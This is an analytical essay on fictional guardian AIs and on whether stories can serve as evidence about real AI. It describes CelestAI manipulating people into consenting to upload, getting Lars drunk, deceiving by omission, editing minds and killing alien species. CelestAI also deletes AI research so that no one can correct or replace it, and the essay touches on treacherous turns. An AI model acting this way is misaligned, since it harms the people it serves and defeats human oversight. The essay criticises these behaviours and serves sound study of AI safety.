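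The machine's doubts come partly from the aliens and partly from its uncertainty about who is human. It has no fixed test for this. It treats people as human because they have desires and ask it to satisfy them, so it serves humans and recognizes humans as the beings it serves. Caroline spots the circle at once. If the people who do nothing but stimulate their brains are no longer human, then in the machine's terms the Change has let them die. She starts talking, and the figure falls:

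| What the machine hears | Action potential afterwards |
|---|---|
| Caroline says that she hasn't been human since the Change, because people need something to work for | 3.8 |
| She says that it is too late to save people like AnneMarie | 3.2 |
| She says that nobody escapes from neural stimulation, and that the machine will have to help more people into it | 2.8 |
| She says that, given enough time, everyone will fall in | 1.4 |
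| She concludes that the Change will cause far more death than it prevented | 1.12 |
| Lawrence says that he agrees | 1.002 |
| Lawrence asks the machine to start stimulating his own pleasure centre | 0.999 |

The largest proportional drop comes when Caroline claims that everyone will succumb eventually, a claim that is weaker than it sounds. Suppose 1 percent of the remaining people succumb each century. About 37 percent are left after 10,000 years and about 1 in 23,000 after 100,000 years, so she is right in the long run. But suppose the most susceptible people succumb first and the rest learn from them, so that the rate starts at 1 percent and halves every century. Then about 98 percent of people never succumb. Caroline has no figures for either case, and neither Lawrence nor the machine asks for any.

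At 0.999, Prime Intellect has to reverse the Change, but Lawrence has already warned that it lacks the resources to do so. It cannot resolve the conflict, and everything around Lawrence and Caroline dissolves. Caroline later tells her daughter that they tricked the machine and it broke. Lawrence could no longer correct Prime Intellect, but he could still help crash it, without knowing whether anything would exist afterwards.

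Lawrence and Caroline end up in an empty world, apparently mortal, and raise a family there. Caroline decides that their descendants should live with Stone Age tools. She hides from them that a bow can shoot arrows, to delay the day when somebody shoots his brother. She accepts that some of them will die because they have to hunt at close range. Lawrence never approves of the plan but goes along with it. In her last moments, Caroline is still wondering what it would mean if this way of living didn't work either.

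### What Williams blamed

In his essay, Williams criticized Prime Intellect for having no goals deeper than people's immediate desires. The theorists he had been reading distinguished short-term goals, such as those for a single project, from "supergoals", which define a machine's purpose and ethics. The Three Laws don't make this distinction. He thought the laws might be adequate for a machine that only had to pass as human in conversation, but not for one with godlike power. He also blamed Lawrence, who could have installed something better and who let the machine get out of control when he might have stopped it.

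Prime Intellect's badly drawn rules harm the aliens and the people who stimulate their own brains. Rules that protected a wider range of beings would have spared the aliens. Prime Intellect might have hesitated before helping AnneMarie if it had looked beyond the next request.

The lock-out is a separate failure. Lawrence knows that the aliens are suffering because of his definition, and he could rewrite it if the Debugger still worked. Engineers often write bad definitions, but most do limited damage because somebody notices and changes them. Williams called the lock-out Lawrence's "real failure", but then asked what exactly was wrong that Lawrence couldn't fix.

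Caroline's complaint is about human happiness, and it would still apply if the machine did everything its makers intended. Even if Lawrence got the Debugger back, revived the aliens and stopped the machine from stimulating anyone's pleasure centres, her tattoos would still come and go with a wish. He could tell the machine to grant fewer wishes or to let people die, but most people in Cyberspace don't want that, and he would be imposing hardship on them for their own good.

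### Can people be happy with nothing left to do?

Williams supported the complaint with an example from casinos, where he knew blackjack card counters so skilled that they could follow a whole table of cards without thinking. They won and lost tens of thousands of dollars an hour but could barely hide their boredom, because they knew they would come out ahead over time. He concluded that fun and happiness are states while life is a process, and that finishing a task pleases us because it changes us. In his technical notes, Williams compared a hunter who makes a spear, kills a deer and eats it with a factory worker who turns hydraulic cylinders all day and never sees the crane they go into. The hunter's spear will break, so he will always have a reason to make another. Prime Intellect does all the work and never breaks, so it leaves people no such reason.

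These observations are better evidence than Caroline's boredom, because the card counters were real people. But they are one man's anecdotes about a game he called simple enough to master completely. Someone who has tired of blackjack may still enjoy the violin, which nobody masters completely. Williams also said that he hadn't really agreed with the book's depressing point about technology when he wrote it, though he thought it deserved consideration. Experiments have also tested whether ordinary people would turn down a perfect simulated life.

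Williams's own life offers a small example in support of Caroline's view. In *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, he explained that he hadn't finished the sequel because he had become absorbed in teaching himself alternative building techniques, filling his garage with test samples. The work had given him a purpose, which made it hard to write about people who had none.

### Good intentions and a melted ice cap

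Williams didn't find it believable that Prime Intellect's powers work without fail until the end of the story. He wrote that a machine might make very few mistakes, but unless its understanding and control were both perfect, it could always cause something unexpected, and the possible damage would grow in proportion to its power. He illustrated this with another of his stories, *Passages in the Void* (2002).

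The machines in that story cure diseases, talk people out of war and clean up the damage from early industry. About six thousand years after their invention, an ice age begins, which they and the humans regard as a nuisance. The machines use giant mirrors and greenhouse gases to warm the planet, but warm it too much. Both ice caps melt and the sea rises sixty metres. Without the weight of three kilometres of ice, Antarctica rises unevenly and splits open into volcanoes, whose soot causes a permanent winter. Humanity dies out. The machines are then afraid to touch the Earth's climate in case they make it worse, so they look for other worlds where they can recreate people from stored records.

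Nobody in *Passages in the Void* has written a bad rule, and the machines want to undo their mistake as much as any human would. A better definition of "human" or a working Debugger wouldn't have saved anyone. Williams thought a real superintelligence would probably resemble these machines more than it would Prime Intellect, so he wanted its ethics to include rules for managing risk. Prime Intellect hardly seems to need such rules, because its control is nearly perfect.

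### The ending as a success

Williams also offered a second reading of his novel, in which Caroline and Lawrence wake up in Cyberspace in an unwritten ninth chapter. This would mean that the machine never broke down for good, and that everything in chapter eight, including the hunger, ageing and death, was the machine working properly. It had been serving the wrong needs and was now finding out how to keep people happy in the long term. Caroline would be furious when she woke up, so the machine might have to make her forget. Williams planned a sequel based on everybody waking up in Cyberspace, although he warned that it wouldn't be quite that simple.

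On this reading, the machine no longer has the flaw that Williams blamed in his essay. It has stopped taking people's immediate wishes as its guide because it has learned, as he put it, that it can't rely entirely on what people think they need. But the humanoids believed that too. A machine acting on that belief here would have let Caroline grow old, bury Lawrence and die believing that she had won, all without asking her permission. Lawrence's limit on altering people was supposed to prevent this.

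## How does CelestAI satisfy people's values and still distort them?

CelestAI, the machine in Iceman's story, also needs people's permission before it alters them. It is so good at getting it that almost everyone on Earth ends up living as a cartoon pony inside a computer, and most are happy there. It kills intelligent species on other planets to build more computers.

### What Hanna wrote into the goal

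In *Friendship is Optimal*, according to its fan-written TV Tropes entry, the toy company Hasbro hires Hofvarpnir Studios to make an online game for *My Little Pony*'s unexpected new audience. The studio's chief executive, Hanna, is one of the world's leading AI experts. Loki, an AI she made for an earlier game, showed signs of wanting to take over the world, and the studio shut it down. Hanna is afraid that a badly designed AI will destroy humanity, so she hurries to build a safe one first. She models it on Princess Celestia, a character in the cartoon, and its only goal is to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies.

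TV Tropes contributors criticize Hanna for tunnel vision. She is rich enough to develop whatever AI she thinks the world needs, but she builds the one that suits a toy company's contract. CelestAI's goal includes ponies for commercial reasons, and they remain in it long after Hasbro has stopped mattering.

CelestAI learns what people value by studying them, and once it has uploaded someone, it understands that person's mind completely, so unlike Prime Intellect, it doesn't have to rely on requests. David, a lonely student who becomes a unicorn called Light Sparks, can walk on four legs immediately but has to learn magic from scratch, almost certainly because he values learning it that way. CelestAI makes no moral judgement about the values it finds, and some players spend their time in the game killing things because that satisfies them.

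The words "through friendship and ponies" limit how CelestAI may satisfy those values. In rough notation, for each person i it looks for the life L that gives

the largest V(i, L), provided that L is in P

V(i, L) is how fully life L satisfies person i's values, and P is the set of lives that involve friendship and ponies. Suppose the best human life would satisfy 95 percent of a man's values and the best pony life 80 percent. CelestAI chooses the pony life because the human one isn't in P. If changing his mind would raise the pony life's score from 80 to 99 percent, CelestAI also has a reason to want that change, and the reason is stronger the less he likes ponies. CelestAI therefore distorts his values in both ways, first by serving a narrowed version of them and then by trying to change him to fit that version.

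CelestAI sometimes adapts the setting instead, and some of its departures from the cartoon let it change people's minds less. The ponies are vegetarian, for example, but plants that taste like meat grow there for anyone who misses it.

Hanna also prohibited CelestAI from coercing anyone into uploading. People must agree, in speech or writing, to the upload and to later changes to their minds. But under her loose definitions, a person who agrees doesn't have to be well informed or sober, and arranging events so that someone will agree doesn't count as coercion.

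Finally, the goal applies only to humans, so Hanna had to define "human". Her definition seems to depend on how a creature's brain is organized. CelestAI has no reason to protect anything that doesn't meet this definition, and can use its matter to build computers.

### From a game to an empty planet

CelestAI controls every character in the game that isn't a player, and at first many players don't know this. It seldom lies outright, because people who caught it might stop trusting it. Instead, it misleads them by leaving things out or by relying on the exact words of a promise.

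David makes friends in the game with a shy unicorn called Butterscotch. When he stands up for her against a pony who bullies her, the game raises his kindness score by two. The friendship becomes a romance before he uploads, while Butterscotch is still a character that CelestAI operates. CelestAI then appeals to his loneliness, telling him that women chase "alpha bad boys" and that people have lied to him about wanting a nice man. When he agrees to move into the game, CelestAI gives Butterscotch a neural network of her own, making her a separate mind. She keeps most of her history but loses some of it, including the constant bullying.

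Many of the first people to upload are dying, and for them it looks like a good choice. A girl called Rachel runs away from her abusive mother to an upload centre and becomes a pegasus named Almond Tart. Later, people with essential but unsatisfying jobs start to upload, and life gets worse for everyone who stays. CelestAI never has to threaten anybody, because each person who uploads makes it harder for the next to refuse, just as each household that accepted the humanoids did in Two Rivers.

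It can also keep asking. The upload destroys a person's body, so somebody who agrees once can't go back, while somebody who refuses has to go on refusing. If the chance that a person gives in during any month is p, then

chance of having agreed after n months = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person had only a 5 percent chance of agreeing to upload each month, about 95 percent would have agreed after five years. The true chance would fall as the most stubborn people became the only ones left, but it would also rise as shops and hospitals closed. In the story, the last man on Earth still refuses, and he dies without uploading.

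CelestAI then turns the planet, and everything still alive on it, into computers. It does the same to the rest of the Milky Way and sends copies of itself to other galaxies. In one of them it finds a six-limbed species whose brains fit Hanna's definition, and it persuades them to upload. Other intelligent species don't fit, so it kills them and uses the material. Hanna hadn't thought of this when she wrote the limits on its behaviour.

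### How Lars came to say yes

Lars makes a fortune from the game but thinks ponies are for girls. He is very critical of the deal that allows CelestAI to upload people, but goes along with it for the money and the credit. As people are uploaded, his money buys less and less. A furious restaurant owner uses a frying pan to smash a pony statue outside an upload centre, then threatens Lars with the pan.

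CelestAI forces Lars to come to a centre to talk. It offends him by calling him Hoppy Times, the pony name it has chosen for him. He gets drunk on a single virtual beer, and the story suggests that CelestAI has put a lot of alcohol into his blood. He agrees to upload. When he accuses it of coercion, it says this isn't coercion as its programming defines the word.

One man's first month as a pony is miserable. Then he learns that CelestAI could have changed his brain so that he enjoyed it, but that he would have refused at the start. He asks why it didn't arrange for him to want the change. CelestAI stares at him until he realizes that it did. He asks for the change, gets it, and spends most of his time afterwards on drink and sex, in a society with about 100 mares for every stallion.

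CelestAI followed Hanna's rule both times, but Lars was drunk when he first agreed. The second time, he agreed to escape a misery that CelestAI had left him in so that he would ask. It presumably judged that millions of good years outweighed one bad month.

People influence each other's decisions all the time. A car salesman may wait until a customer's old car has broken down, but he can't make the customer's savings worthless or slip alcohol into his blood, and the customer can sell the car again. A reasonable test of engineered consent is whether the person would still have agreed if he had known what the other party did to get his agreement. By CelestAI's own account, Lars would not have agreed at the start. He might now say he is glad it happened, but CelestAI has edited his mind.

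### A better machine than the other two

The humanoids think sad novels are harmful and use brain surgery as a form of care. Prime Intellect grants wishes without considering the consequences. CelestAI avoids both mistakes because it understands the people it serves better than they understand themselves.

CelestAI would probably suit Caroline better than Prime Intellect did. She complained that nothing she did in Cyberspace mattered, and CelestAI would see how much she valued effort and give her something hard to do. It even lets people die if they ask and it is convinced that death would satisfy their values. Most people show no sign of boredom after hundreds of millions of years, though this is partly because they can ask CelestAI to remove the feeling.

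Iceman also mocked the invented physics that Prime Intellect needed. Hanna daydreams that CelestAI will discover a basic physical law and immediately become omnipotent, then scolds herself for magical thinking, since ordinary computer hardware could hardly do that. CelestAI instead needs years to persuade people. It later gets very advanced microscopic machines, which the TV Tropes contributors call unrealistic, but they think its speed and knowledge of psychology account for most of what it achieves.

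Hanna's goal has at least three separate faults. Each could be fixed in a few words, but she would have had to fix them all, so the forum post that called the story a perfect example of one tiny error makes the problem sound easier than it is. If she had left out the ponies, Lars could have stayed human in the game. If she had required informed and sober consent, fewer people would have uploaded. The aliens would still have died in either case. A definition that covered every intelligent species would have saved them, but CelestAI would still have got Lars drunk.

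Hanna had been able to unplug Loki, but no one gets the chance to unplug CelestAI. It deletes her research from every website it can find and persuades as many of the programmers who understand the work as possible to upload. It has a good reason to do this, because another programmer had accidentally made an AI that was about to release a plague to force everyone's face into a smile, and CelestAI destroyed it. But the same precaution removes the people most likely to notice what is wrong with CelestAI and build something better. Hanna uploads too, and becomes Celestia's sister, Princess Luna.

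### Utopia or horror?

Iceman wrote the story partly to draw attention to AI safety. Contributors to TV Tropes report that some readers took it for wish-fulfilment and had to be told it was cosmic horror. The same contributors found it frightening that CelestAI could arrange events so that almost anyone would agree to upload, and wondered what life was like for those who stayed behind while civilization collapsed.

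Some readers understood that Iceman meant the story as horror but disagreed with him. Chatoyance, who writes fiction set in Iceman's world with his permission, said in *My Recent Polish MLP Magazine Interview!* (2016) that he had perhaps failed to understand his own premise. She said it was a special kind of horror because the outcome was "completely desirable". She thought CelestAI solved the old problem of why a good and all-powerful god would allow evil. In CelestAI's world, every event adds to somebody's satisfaction, and no child dies of cancer. When a reader raised free will, she answered that good parents also work hard to keep evil out of their children's lives.

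Chatoyance's argument works only for those inside the game. It doesn't mention the aliens, and a god who spared one species all suffering by killing the others would have a great deal of evil to explain. Despite her argument, she prefers to write about another pony setting, where bad things still happen, because she thinks all drama is suffering. She noted that most stories in Iceman's world end soon after the upload, since what follows is a travelogue about contentment.

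Readers also compared CelestAI with various alternatives. In *All of iceman's Comments + Replies*, a collection from LessWrong, Iceman argued half in jest that people were more likely to build CelestAI than Clippy, the stock example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. A reader called jbash replied that CelestAI would be "a relatively good outcome as possibilities go". The forum post about Hanna's tiny error, also titled *Friendship is Optimal*, similarly held that humanity had been absurdly lucky, considering what else people in the story were trying to build. In the poster's own fictional setting, a godlike machine would offer ponies only to people whose best possible life included them, and would follow tighter rules on consent.

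Readers will therefore think CelestAI a good result if they compare it with extinction, and a terrible waste if they compare it with the machine Hanna could have built, even if they agree about everything that happens in the story.

The custom-made societies, which *varieties of doom* presents as a cure for loneliness, are harder to judge. Each person lives in a "shard", a version of the pony world built for one person or a small group. Most of the inhabitants are minds that CelestAI designed, and according to Iceman, CelestAI values them as much as it values humans.

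TV Tropes compares the companions to sex slaves but accepts that they are happy and willing. They are willing because CelestAI designed them that way. It had to arrange Lars's circumstances to get his agreement, but it could design Butterscotch's whole mind. If engineered consent is a problem for Lars, it is at least as much of one for her, even though she has no complaints.

When another LessWrong user asked whether AI partners were really good for people, Iceman defended them, replying, "Compared to what alternative?" and saying that lonely men were already suffering. That comparison is fair if the loneliness would exist anyway, but less so if the companion's supplier can also influence how lonely its customers are, as CelestAI can.

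### Does the person who agrees survive?

Chatoyance's novel *Friendship is Optimal: Caelum Est Conterrens*, subtitled "Heaven is Terrifying", also raises a question about identity. Síofra Aisling, a 46-year-old woman in Berlin who hates her job, agrees to upload. Over ten hours, wires thinner than a blood cell grow through her brain and record every connection in it. The machinery then freezes what is left of her, shatters it to powder and packs the powder for compost.

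CelestAI alters her recorded brain pattern before waking her as a pony called Lavender Rhapsody. It replaces most of the pattern with an improved standard version, because every human brain has those parts in common. It repairs old injuries, including one from a childhood bicycle crash that had taken away half her sense of smell. It also removes any discomfort she might feel at having hooves.

Lavender can remember walking past the plastic pony outside the centre but can't remember agreeing. CelestAI explains that memories of the last few minutes seldom survive the process, and assures her that she stated her wish "in a clear and firm voice". Nothing in the narration confirms this, so the only evidence that Lavender consented is the word of CelestAI, which wanted her to.

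Síofra asks whether she is still herself. CelestAI asks for her name and her old name. She remembers her former life, concludes that she has answered her own question, and feels ashamed of having made a fuss. But a copy with Síofra's memories would give the same answers whether Síofra had survived or died, so the answers are no evidence either way.

A reader of Chatoyance's interview said he was horrified that the machine destroys a person who expected a wonderful life, and a second being with his memories gets that life instead. He would have been happier if people thought of the upload as a child, because a parent can welcome a child's good fortune without expecting to share it.

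Chatoyance answered that a mind is a pattern of information, so a perfect copy is the same person, just as two copies of a music file are the same song. She thought that anyone who felt otherwise must still believe in a soul. But if the machine made the copy and left the original alive, the two would have different experiences from then on, and the original could object to dying without believing in a soul. Her answer also covers only perfect copies, and in her novel CelestAI discards most of the original and corrects the rest. She could reply that the discarded parts weren't what made Síofra an individual, but CelestAI decided which parts those were. In the same discussion, Chatoyance admitted that she was "stuck seeing both sides", though she would upload if she could.

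### What Iceman said in 2023

In November 2023, eleven years after the story's release, Iceman explained in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* why he thought it hadn't predicted how AI turned out. A decade earlier, he wrote, people expected an AI to reason with symbols and try to maximize a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes. Somebody would write a "seed AI" that repeatedly improved its own source code. Because human values are complicated and easy to get wrong, the programmers would probably make a mistake in the formula, and the AI would end up with goals that conflicted with people's. CelestAI, with its handwritten goal and faulty definitions, fits these expectations.

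The AI systems of 2023 came from deep learning, in which a computer adjusts a large neural network little by little until it performs well on examples. Nobody writes out the network's goal the way Hanna wrote out CelestAI's. In a separate LessWrong argument about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Iceman said that deep learning systems didn't look likely to "FOOM", meaning improve themselves explosively. He said the usual training method didn't look likely to produce a "treacherous turn" either, in which an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough to misbehave. The institute's decade of theoretical work seemed irrelevant to him if deep learning was the way to advanced AI.

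According to the strongest reply in that exchange, an explosion of self-improvement could not start until AI systems could develop their own software without close help from a skilled programmer. Systems at the time couldn't do that, so Iceman could conclude very little from the lack of an explosion. This is a good answer, because the older theory did not predict an early explosion. It gives no reason to expect one later, but people can check whether its condition has been met.

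CelestAI knows what Hanna meant but acts on what she wrote. Commenters on *varieties of doom* also disputed what the older theory claimed about understanding, arguing over a passage by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One read him as saying that a superintelligent AI would understand what its makers had meant, but the same AI early in its training would not. The timing matters because if an AI understands people before its goal is fixed, its makers might be able to use that understanding to set the goal. Hanna couldn't do this because she had to write down CelestAI's goal before it understood people.

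The aliens die because of a definition in a fixed goal, so that part of the story depends heavily on the older picture. Lars's upload depends on it less, because it requires only a very persuasive machine that gains something when people say yes, however its makers built it.

Iceman has also become stricter about the evidence he expects for a danger. He reminded LessWrong that people in computer security expect a working demonstration of an attack before they take it seriously. Without an example, he argued, nobody has good grounds to believe a feared problem is real. A user called niplav objected that cryptographers were already holding a conference in 2006 on how to protect codes from quantum computers, when the best demonstration was a machine that had factored 15 into 3 and 5. The cryptographers were right not to wait, but they also had a mathematical proof that the same method would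 work on much larger numbers if someone could build a big enough machine, and nobody has a comparable proof about CelestAI.

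## Why does an invented outcome tell us so little about real ones?

Nobody has a proof about CelestAI or a working example, but many readers argue from the story. Yudkowsky called this generalizing from fictional evidence. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the term to a talk he gave in 2003.

Yudkowsky made the full case in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He wrote that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time the first response mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He accepted that these people knew the stories were fiction, but he thought a story could distort someone's reasoning without making them believe anything false.

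### One line through the future

A forecaster who doesn't know what will happen can spread probability over several outcomes, but a storyteller has to pick one. Yudkowsky wrote that characters can be ignorant, but their author can't say "I don't know". He showed the difference with a parody in which Bob Merkelthud creeps into an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45 percent. Nobody would want to read a whole novel like this.

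Williamson also had to decide whether the device Sledge used to attack the humanoids' brain would work or fail. A forecaster might have given it a 10 percent chance of working, or 60 percent, but readers who see it fail can't tell what chance Williamson would have given it.

In the comments on *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, a reader doubted that missing probabilities were the real problem. Yudkowsky replied that a stock market analyst must be able to say that the market has a 60 percent chance of rising and a 40 percent chance of falling. If the analyst instead rolls a ten-sided die, gets a seven and announces that the market will fall, the client never learns that a rise was more likely.

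Another commenter complained that the only probabilities in the essay were made up, and that Yudkowsky hadn't estimated how often people commit the fallacy or how much it harms them. That is true, since the essay gives reasons to expect the mistake but doesn't measure it.

### Ninety-eight bits out of a hundred

Yudkowsky next argued that a detailed scenario needs a lot of evidence before it is worth discussing. He measured evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds of a claim (a likelihood ratio of 2). Someone who begins by asking whether AIs will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has jumped to what he called a 100-bit proposition without the 98 bits of evidence needed to single it out.

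A 100-bit proposition starts at odds of 1 to 2^100, or about 1 to a million million million million million. After n bits of evidence in its favour,

odds = 2^(n − 100)

After 98 bits of evidence the odds are 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. Two more bits make the odds even, and another five raise the probability to about 97 percent. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to single out the possibility from all the others, and a film lets its viewers skip that step. If someone has lost a ring on a long beach, whether it is under a particular pebble is a question with a definite answer, but that pebble is a poor place to start looking.

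The figure of 100 bits is only an illustration, since nobody has calculated one for *The Matrix*. The argument is also stronger against a whole plot than against the lesson people draw from it. Singling out Williamson's future, with its free trials, brain on Wing IV and surgery for the discontented, would take an enormous amount of evidence. Much less would justify asking whether a machine told to protect people might protect them too much, because that could happen in a vast number of ways. Most people who cite Williamson probably mean this broader claim. If so, the details that make his story convincing are not evidence for it.

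### A war on Alpha Centauri

Stories also influence which questions people ask. Yudkowsky wrote that *The Matrix* makes people think of robot armies, and so of who will win. They are less likely to consider that engineers could build many different sorts of mind, or that the outcome might depend on the starting conditions. He compared this to a debate that opens by asking whether to cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich.

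Readers who start with "With Folded Hands", a story about guardian machines, tend to ask whether safety is worth the loss of freedom, as though a machine couldn't offer both. They have less reason to ask why anyone would give a machine a single permanent rule, or release it everywhere before trying it in one town.

According to the *Terminator* films, nuclear war would begin on August 29, 1997, and Yudkowsky noted that viewers didn't spend that day in fallout shelters. But when he said, "Suppose we build a very smart AI," people asked, "Didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" He thought they used the same tone they would have used if the war had really happened on Alpha Centauri. They treated the film as a historical case from somewhere similar to Earth. The forum post about Hanna's tiny error treats Iceman's story the same way.

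People also generalize from cases automatically. Anyone who has seen three zebras expects the fourth to behave like the others. Yudkowsky thought people do the same with the Borg, the cold half-machine villains of *Star Trek*, when they hear about connecting brains to computers. Someone who has read Williamson, Williams and Iceman has read about three guardian machines that ruined people's lives, and this can feel like a pattern even though nobody has observed such a machine.

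Yudkowsky admitted he had made the mistake himself. In a discussion of brain-computer links, someone said that Tunç Blumenthal, the most technologically advanced traveller in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, didn't seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled, then realized he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

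### What an author's choice is worth

He allowed one exception. He could have said that Vinge chose to portray Tunç as crippled, for reasons that might or might not reflect Vinge's best forecast. The choice would count as evidence of what Vinge believed, and people could give it as much weight as Vinge's opinion deserved.

Such an opinion is worth most if the author knows the subject well, was trying to be right as well as entertaining, and gave reasons that other people can examine. A record of the author's earlier forecasts would also help, provided it included the failures. One commenter on the essay pointed out that people remember Arthur C. Clarke for predicting communications satellites and John Brunner for predicting computer worms, but forget the space pirates who steered by slide rule while robots served them rum.

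Above all, the author's beliefs must have affected the plot. If he would have written the same disaster whatever he expected to happen, we can't learn from it what he expected. Williams's novel is weak evidence by this standard, because he shaped its account of AI development to suit the plot.

### Futures too dull to film

The needs of a plot also affect which futures readers hear about. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without another civilization replacing it. He thought this might be much more likely than a war in which human heroes defeat an invasion of monsters or robots, but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch". If people learn what is realistic from films and novels, they will overrate dramatic futures and dismiss dull ones as far-fetched. He called this the good-story bias.

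Dull futures for a guardian machine are easy to imagine. A manufacturer might recall the humanoids after a month because they kept locking kitchens, or they might be quite useful and slightly annoying for fifty years, like a strict building code. Neither would have made a good novelette for *Astounding*, and Williamson admitted to McCaffery that writers may prefer the improbable. Readers who know guardian machines only from fiction will therefore seldom have read about such outcomes.

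Bostrom thought that correcting for the bias would shift probability towards disasters that make poor stories, and might raise the estimated total risk, so the bias isn't simply a reason to worry less. Guardian machines could lead to dull but bad outcomes, such as a gradual loss of skills that nobody notices for a century.

Bostrom only asked readers to suppose that fiction shapes their sense of what is realistic, and he called the data on how people misjudge risks ambiguous. Psychologists have since run experiments on how far stories persuade people.

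### Why detail makes a forecast more convincing

More of the details in a story have to be right for it to come true, so each one makes it less probable. Readers often feel the opposite. The rule they break is simple. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

because B happens every time that A and B both happen.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments on this in 1983. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. In a separate test that April, 245 students at the University of British Columbia estimated the chance of a deadly flood, with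 or without an earthquake to cause it. The averages in the table are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high guesses.

| Who answered | Outcome alone | Average | Outcome with a cause | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Suspension of US–Soviet relations | 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and suspension of relations | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | A 30 percent drop in US oil consumption | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices and the same drop | 0.36% |
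| Students | A flood in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | A California earthquake that causes such a flood | 3.1% |

The professionals judged an invasion and a diplomatic break together to be more than three times as probable as a break alone, though the combination cannot be more probable. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people partly answer an easier question. It is hard to judge how likely both events are together, but easy to see that an invasion would make a break quite likely.

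A motive can have the same effect. The researchers described a secretive businessman under police investigation and asked 171 students to rank what the police might conclude. Some lists included the possibility that he had killed an employee. Others added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police. Students ranked the murder slightly higher when it came with this motive, although he might have killed the employee for many other reasons.

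In the most famous of these experiments, participants judged whether a woman called Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Critics have objected that, in ordinary conversation, someone given that choice might take "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. The forecasting experiment avoids this problem because, as Yudkowsky noted in *Conjunction Fallacy*, each group saw only one statement and had nothing to contrast it with.

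The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is wrong. Perhaps the first group guessed too low because nobody thought of Poland. A scenario can remind people of a way an outcome could happen that they had overlooked. Tversky and Kahneman agreed that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way to judge its probability.

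Williamson gives a cause for almost every step in the fall of Two Rivers, from the bank's refusal of credit to the humanoids on the delivery trucks. These details make the story easy to believe, but they would make it less likely to be right as a forecast, because each is one more thing that would have to happen.

### Can a story work as a thought experiment?

Scientists and philosophers also reason from invented events, which complicates the case so far against fiction as evidence. Einstein imagined a physicist shut in a box in remote space that some outside agent was accelerating. By working out what the physicist would see, he reached one of the principles behind general relativity. The philosopher Catherine Elgin holds that some works of fiction are thought experiments. If she is right, and if thought experiments can produce knowledge, those works can too.

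In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, Norton argues that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument presented as a vivid story or picture. Thinking alone can't produce new facts about the world, so the facts must come in as premises, whether or not anyone states them. People are therefore justified in believing the result only as far as the written-out argument supports it.

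Norton tests this view on pairs of thought experiments that reach opposite conclusions. In one pair, a helicopter rotor pushes a mass of air m downwards each second at speed v, giving a lift of mv. If an engineer doubles the rotor's radius and halves its speed, it moves twice as much air at half the speed, so the lift is still 2m × v/2 = mv. If he could repeat this forever, he would end up with an infinitely large rotor that doesn't turn but still lifts the helicopter. But if he starts with a rotor that isn't turning, it has no lift however many times he doubles its size, so an infinitely large rotor at rest has no lift either.

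Both versions are easy to picture, so vividness can't show which is right. On Norton's account, at least one of the arguments must contain a false premise or a bad inference, though the error may be hard to find.

Asimov and Williamson both imagined robots with rules for protecting people, but they imagined very different results. Each story could be true of a different machine. The stories conflict only if someone takes each as showing what any protective machine would do. In that case, rereading them won't settle which is right, and the reader has to find out where the arguments differ. One difference is that Asimov's robots have an explicit ranking of their duties and Williamson's don't.

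In *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, Brown disagrees with Norton and thinks that some thought experiments give people knowledge that doesn't depend on observation. Galileo's argument about falling bodies shows why this view is tempting. If heavy stones fall faster than light ones, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is heavier, so it should also fall faster. The contradiction seems to refute the theory without anyone dropping a stone.

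Even if Brown is right about cases like this, "With Folded Hands" works differently. Galileo's opponent contradicts himself, but there would be no contradiction if a humanoid let Aurora cook while it watched the knife. Williamson's ending is one of many possible outcomes, and Brown's view gives no reason to think it more likely than the others.

Philosophers also disagree about whether people learn much from fiction in general. In *Book Symposium*, a summary of his book *Imagining and Knowing*, Currie argues that people often exaggerate how much they can learn from fiction. According to Boyd's *Learning from Fiction?*, Currie's main reason is that scientists and philosophers test their claims by experiment, argument and peer review, but nobody does this for the claims in a novel. Boyd replies that Currie misunderstands science, which aims at bold discoveries that often overturn older ones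 and may themselves be overturned. A review of *Imagining and Knowing* complained that the first part of the book "strongly stacks the odds" against learning from fiction.

Boyd has a point about where ideas come from, because a bold guess can come from a novel as easily as from a laboratory. But scientists don't accept a guess until someone has tested it, and Williamson's readers had no humanoid to test.

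### When is it fair to cite a story?

A more modest defence treats stories as illustrations. Fisher's *In defence of fictional examples* compares three kinds of example a philosopher can use: a real case, a scenario made up for the purpose, and an episode from existing fiction. He argues that the last can offer benefits in some circumstances. One may be that a borrowed story is less likely to suit the philosopher's argument too neatly, because somebody else wrote it for other reasons.

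A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked whether someone writing about AI could mention Prime Intellect as one way that a machine's moral programming might break down in conditions its designer hadn't considered. Another commenter, who was writing a paper on self-replicating killing machines in space, thought this might sometimes be worthwhile because the novel makes an abstract problem easier to understand. But he worried that its vividness would also make the problem seem more likely than it was. At his own talks, though, some listeners hadn't taken the danger very seriously because it sounded like science fiction. He suggested citing fiction only if it is directly relevant, there is a good reason to credit it, and the bias doesn't do too much damage.

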